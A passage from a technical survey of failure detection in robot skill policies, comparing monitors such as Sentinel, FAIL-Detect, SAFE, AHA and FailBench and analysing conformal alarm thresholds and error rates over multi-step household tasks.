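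Google announced successors to both models in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the new orchestrator, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents the new action model, which can control a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes the same division of labour as before. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced another action model, aimed at greater dexterity, reliability and safety.

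Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google's figures for the July orchestrator. The orchestrator identified when to stop or complete an action with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It placed a task's progress in the correct one of five bands, such as 0–20% complete, 57.4% of the time.

An average error of about a second might be good enough for the kettle, but the timing rule depends on the longest delay, which an average doesn't reveal.

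The same report says that the new orchestrator can plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This removes pauses, but the next step may depend on how the current one ends. While the robot is filling the kettle, it can plan to place it next, but it still has to check the water before acting on that plan.

### Hazards during a task

A language model can propose conditions that no programmer listed, which is an advantage over RAPs and PLANEX. DoReMi's planner wrote that no obstacle should be in front of the robot, and a similar planner might write that the socket by the sink should stay dry. The language model already contains the general knowledge that Bouguerra and colleagues had to put into a database.

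A robot with such knowledge may still fail to use it at the right moment. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests this in simulated households, where an agent built on a vision-language model carries out daily tasks and must deal with dangers that arise. It evaluates how the agent proceeds as well as whether it finishes. Even the best models did not consistently recognise and reduce the risks. The main difficulty seemed to be noticing the dangers. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer but less successful at the tasks.

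IS-Bench's simulator changes only in response to the agent's actions. The benchmark could therefore test whether an agent leaves a heater on, but not whether it notices that a washer has worn out or a child has moved the kettle. A robot that did well on the benchmark might still fail to look for changes it hadn't caused.

The Gemini Robotics Team used the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, whose questions about text, images and videos are based on real injury reports. In one scenario, a small boy has put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to say which injury is likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would reduce the risk. The team reports that its 2025 orchestrator recognised risks better than its predecessor. This tests knowledge of hazards more than monitoring, because the model is asked about a possible injury, while a robot making tea would have to notice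 one without being asked.

A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing the division between layers. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* describes it as a test of detecting commands that will lead to harm. According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, it also measures whether the orchestrator can refuse unsafe actions from the action model and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. The same article reports that the new orchestrator can detect people approaching and stop the robot, which is a requirement from outside the plan, like the one needed for the unattended heater.

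Language models have made it much easier to list hazards such as the dripping tap, but the robot still needs a detector that can recognize the water, and it has to keep checking after the tap closes.

### Recovery without a separate monitor

Some researchers expect skill policies to become good enough to recover by themselves. A policy that receives new images throughout a movement can correct many errors before any part of the system reports a failure, as Chip did by tracking each piece of trash while approaching it. An end-to-end policy, which maps images and an instruction directly to motion, might extend this to whole tasks.

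The Gemini Robotics Team describes a humanoid packing a bag, controlled by an action model that can write short plain-language notes for its own use before each movement. When a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the next note was to pick it up with the left hand. After the robot grasped a tennis ball, the next step in the notes was to put the ball in the bag. The team concludes that such a model has an implicit awareness of success and doesn't need an explicit detector for these short movements. People or another program can also inspect the notes to see what the robot will do next.

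This is a plausible account of short movements, but the evidence for longer tasks is less favourable. The action model alone made at most 44% progress on the team's eight long tasks, while the action model and orchestrator together often came near 80%. That gap can't all be due to monitoring, because the orchestrator is a larger model that also plans better and can search the web. The team did not test the full system with only its success detection removed.

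In simulated tests for Inner Monologue, Huang and colleagues gave whole instructions directly to a learned policy called CLIPort, without a language model. In one version, CLIPort acted for a fixed number of steps, and in the other, a perfect detector stopped it as soon as the task was complete. The detector raised success from 24% to 74% at picking and placing blocks, and from 32% to 94% at putting all the blocks in a bowl. Without the detector, CLIPort could evidently reach the goal but probably went on to disturb the result. CLIPort scored 0% with or without the detector on two tasks absent from its training, matching and mismatching blocks with bowls.

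CLIPort is an old policy, and newer ones may be better at stopping. But a policy's ability to recover still depends on what its sensors can detect. The humanoid could pick up the bottle because the fall was visible. More images of a closed metal kettle would not help a robot decide whether to switch on the heater, since they would not show what is inside.

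## Failure detectors for learned skills, 2023–2026

Gat and Firby asked programmers to write failure reports into their skills. Nobody writes a learned skill line by line, so researchers have tried adding a separate program that monitors the skill and reports failures.

### Why imitation provides no failure signal

Most of the skills in these studies were learned by imitation. People demonstrate a task many times, and training adjusts the policy until it responds to similar camera images with similar movements. As Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, imitation gives the policy no reward function (a formula that scores how well the robot is doing) and no examples of failure, because the demonstrations are all successful. If the policy misses the kettle's handle, it receives an image unlike those in its training but still produces another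 movement, since movements are its only output. SayCan's value functions did estimate success, but they were learned by trial and error, which pure imitation doesn't use.

Many of these policies don't signal the end of a task either. In the tests for *SAFE* (2025), a simulator ended some runs when it detected that the task was complete. The other runs, including all those on a real robot, ended at a time limit. *SAFE* also explains that a detector matters because vision-language-action models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones.

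### Comparing successive predictions

Many learned policies predict a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then predict again from a new image. Successive predictions therefore overlap. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use the overlap to detect erratic behaviour:

1. The policy generates a batch of possible movement sequences from the current image.
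2. The robot carries out the first part of one sequence, and the policy generates a new batch from a new image.
3. The monitor measures how much the two batches differ for the moments that both cover.
4. It adds the difference to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The monitor compares batches of samples because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Two single samples could differ by chance even when nothing is wrong.

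This check misses a policy that does the wrong thing smoothly. If the gripper slips on the tap handle and the policy continues its usual closing motion, its successive predictions still agree. Agia and colleagues therefore add a vision-language model, which receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time, and the time limit. The combined monitor, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either part does. Each cell in the table gives the share of failures detected, the share of successful runs with a false alarm, and the average time from the start of a run to the alarm. For the two simulated tasks, the times come from runs in unfamiliar conditions.

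| Task | Consistency check | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated, mostly erratic failures | 99%, 6%, 14.7 s | 77%, 9%, 21.0 s | 100%, 13%, 14.3 s |
| Covering an object, simulated, mostly smooth failures | 12%, 7%, 7.7 s | 85%, 7%, 12.0 s | 88%, 11%, 8.7 s |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 80%, 10%, 9.8 s | 90%, 0%, 12.9 s | 100%, 10%, 9.6 s |

The two parts complement each other, but combining them raised more false alarms in simulation. The result for the chair rests on only ten successful and ten failed runs. Agia and colleagues used a different vision-language model for each simulated task, and the choice mattered a great deal. GPT-4o, which they used for the box task, raised false alarms on 95% of the successful runs in the object-covering task.

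The times include the part of the run before anything went wrong, so they do not show how quickly Sentinel responds to a fault. CIRCA's timing rule requires the delay between the fault and the response. GPT-4o alone took 14 seconds on average to answer, too slow for a kettle that overflows in four. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they assign urgent failures to the consistency check.

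That check may be slow too. When Xu and colleagues tested it with 256 samples per prediction, each calculation took 1.45 seconds, and the alarm usually came after the average successful run would have ended. They used other tasks and left out the vision-language model, so their finding doesn't contradict the results for Sentinel, but it suggests that speed depends heavily on the policy and the computer.

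### Detecting unusual images

In their own system, FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues train a small model on observations from successful demonstrations and use it to score how unusual each new observation is. They tested several ways of computing this score on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The best one took about 0.04 seconds per score.

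The main measure of FAIL-Detect's performance is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. With the best score chosen for each setting, FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those figures are slightly optimistic because a user would have to choose one score in advance.

The weakness of this approach is that unusual observations don't always mean failure. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold under familiar conditions and then changed the scene. In one test, the robot had to wipe up the spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. Most of their scores did worse after such changes, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. They may be right,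 but a household robot should still be able to work with a new towel.

Agia and colleagues found the same problem with three detectors based on image similarity. When they changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors flagged every successful run as a failure.

### Reading a policy's internal features

*SAFE* introduces a detector of the same name that learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Its input is the policy's internal features, the numbers that the policy's network computes just before turning them into movements. A small second network converts these features into a failure score at each step. For training, people only have to label each run as a success or a failure, not mark when it went wrong. Computing the score adds less than a millisecond per step.

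SAFE reports tests of its failure detector with three vision-language-action models in simulation, and with one of them, π0-FAST, on a real Franka arm. The arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Three tasks were repeatedly left out of training to test the detector on tasks it had not seen. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so 50% is again equivalent to guessing.

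| | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average | 81% | 78% |
| Real arm | 87% | 64% |

What SAFE learned about failure carried over to new tasks in simulation, but much of it did not on the real arm. With some of the simulated policies, failures from different tasks produced similar features. The designers found no such pattern on the real arm and suspect that its failures were too varied. In the same study, the consistency check's performance depended heavily on the policy. With ten samples per prediction, it scored 85% on unseen tasks with π0-FAST and 48% with the related π0.

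Some of SAFE's alarms report the kind of failure a sequencer needs to detect. In simulation, SAFE raised an alarm when two policies missed their grasp but went on to the placing movement, which is the same mistake as putting an empty kettle on its base. Other alarms are harder to interpret. In one benchmark, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, before any grip could have slipped. These alarms were probably responses to starting scenes from which the policy seldom succeeds. Such a warning is useful to a planner, but it is more like a precondition check than a failure report.

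In one simulator used to test SAFE, successful runs stopped early and failed ones always lasted until the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have scored perfectly. The SAFE evaluation therefore cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one before comparing scores.

A detector of this kind is only partly independent of the skill it monitors. If the policy's features don't distinguish a full kettle from an empty one, a second network can't recover the difference from them. Xu and colleagues observed a similar problem in FAIL-Detect, whose learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was closed, than on the images.

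### Successors in 2026

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two of these ideas, an unusual-feature score and a consistency check. It compares only movements the policy has already generated, so it needs no extra samples. It also needs no examples of failure.

Other designers monitor the objects rather than the policy's internals. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes a detector that scores relations between things that matter to the task and ignores other deviations. On three real tasks, its balanced accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) represent the scene as a graph of objects and relations, and learn from successful demonstrations how the graph normally changes. On six tasks, their detector outperformed those that compare whole images, especially for failures in how objects interact. Such a detector could monitor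 whether the kettle stays under the spout. It would keep working after somebody replaced the policy, whereas a detector like SAFE would need retraining.

A frozen camera is hard to detect from images alone, because an old image of a normal scene still looks normal. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the motion in the images matches the robot's movements. When the researchers replayed frozen images to the policy, the monitor triggered a safe stop in every trial.

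### Asking a vision-language model

The detectors above mostly produce a number, which doesn't tell a planner what went wrong. In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model to answer whether a step succeeded and, if not, explain why. They made the training data by spoiling successful demonstrations in a simulator. Their program loosened the grip halfway, shifted or rotated the gripper's target, swapped the order of movements, or sent the arm to the wrong object. This produced 49,000 images from 79 tasks, with questions and answers. Each image is a grid with one row per camera and one column per stage of the task.

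AHA's yes-or-no answers were right 70% of the time on ten new simulated tasks, 100% on four tasks in another simulator, and 64% on recordings of a real arm. GPT-4o, with five examples in its prompt, scored 61%, 97% and 57%. Duan and colleagues report neither a false-alarm rate nor a delay. The perfect score is weak evidence that AHA can detect failures, because it comes from 130 questions about deliberately generated failures, and a model that always answered "no" might do just as well. Better evidence comes from an existing robot system, where AHA raised task success by 5% on average when it replaced another model as the checker of each step.

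*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges, not including AHA, on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Three quarters of the failures were not staged. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. They may have learned to recognise how the failures in their training data were made, which would also be a concern for AHA.

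The models judged success well when it depended on which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole, no model exceeded 60%. A gripper that closes around a tap handle without turning it is another failure that depends on contact. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to classify the task as a success, and more reasoning didn't correct this. For the kettle, a false success is more dangerous than a false failure. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome improved the best model's score by a little over two points. Newer models may do better, but they would still need a view of the contact.

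### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Sentinel's consistency check, FAIL-Detect and SAFE all set theirs by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the false-alarm rate without assuming the scores follow a particular distribution.

The simplest version uses one number per run, the highest score the run reached. If M successful runs are available for calibration and the permitted false-alarm rate is δ, the threshold is the score in position

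⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a permitted rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 10% chance. FAIL-Detect and SAFE vary the threshold during the run, because the score may rise at certain moments even when nothing is wrong, such as when the gripper first touches an object.

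A strict limit requires many successful runs. For a rate of 5%, the formula needs at least 19, because with fewer the position it gives is past the end of the list. Agia and colleagues used 5% for the chair with only ten runs, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover that test.

The guarantee also depends on the new runs resembling the old ones. SAFE set its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted level on three of five benchmarks. This is a serious limitation because the main reason to use a general policy is to handle new tasks.

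The guarantee also does not cover missed failures. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it, raising false alarms on 10% of successful runs and catching only 10% of failed ones. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a guarantee on detection would require calibrating on failed runs.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train VLA-TuG, a detector that reads a policy's internal features, on the part of each failed run before the failure. They look for an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and the share of failures detected in time above another. An alarm counts as in time only if it comes no later than the moment when a person would have intervened.

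In experiments where such a threshold could be certified, both limits held every time, compared with 57–71% of the time for other detectors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of certified experiments, and in at most 21% for the other detectors. This is the best result of its kind so far, but the guarantee is weak because the limit may fail more than half the time on new tasks. VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, which would help a sequencer choose a response.

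### Errors over twenty steps

These rates apply to one run of one skill, and a household errand may need many. Suppose, for illustration, that an errand has 20 steps, that they are independent, and that a detector gives a false alarm on 10% of successful steps. Even if every step succeeds, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Now suppose that each step fails 5% of the time and the detector catches 90% of failures. An undetected failure then occurs on 0.5% of steps, and the chance of at least one during the errand is

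1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

With the same illustrative figures, only about a third of alarms correspond to real failures. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 fail and 45 of those trigger an alarm, but so do 95 of the 950 successful steps. A robot that repeats the step after every alarm will mostly repeat steps that had already succeeded.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in 20 steps near 10%, the designer would have to limit the chance to about 0.5% per step. By the conformal formula, that requires at least 199 successful calibration runs, and the stricter limit would probably cause the detector to miss more failures. Real steps also aren't independent, since a dirty camera lens could cause errors in all of them.

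### The three duties of a closed skill group

A closed skill group had to signal success, keep the goal true until the sequencer responded, and signal failure. Of the three, the new detectors do best at signalling failure. On familiar tasks, several raise useful though imperfect alarms, often before a person would have intervened.

Failure detectors are weaker at signalling success. When a detector such as SAFE raises no alarm, the task may be complete or still under way, so the robot needs another signal that it can move on. Vision-language models can provide one, but the best judge in *FailBench* had a balanced accuracy of only 77%, and it judged complete recordings rather than tasks in progress.

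The reported tests do not measure whether a policy keeps the goal satisfied after reaching it. In one of SAFE's simulators, the run ended as soon as the task was complete, so the policy could not undo the result. On the real arm, every run continued until its time limit, but the published scores show only how well the detector separated failed runs from successful ones, not how often the arm reached the goal and then undid it.

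This gap matters more for policies learned by imitation than it did for Firby's hand-written skills, because demonstrations usually end soon after the task is done and so include few examples of waiting. After filling a kettle, the policy might hold it still, tip it, or open the tap again, and a test that stops when the kettle is full would record all three as successes.
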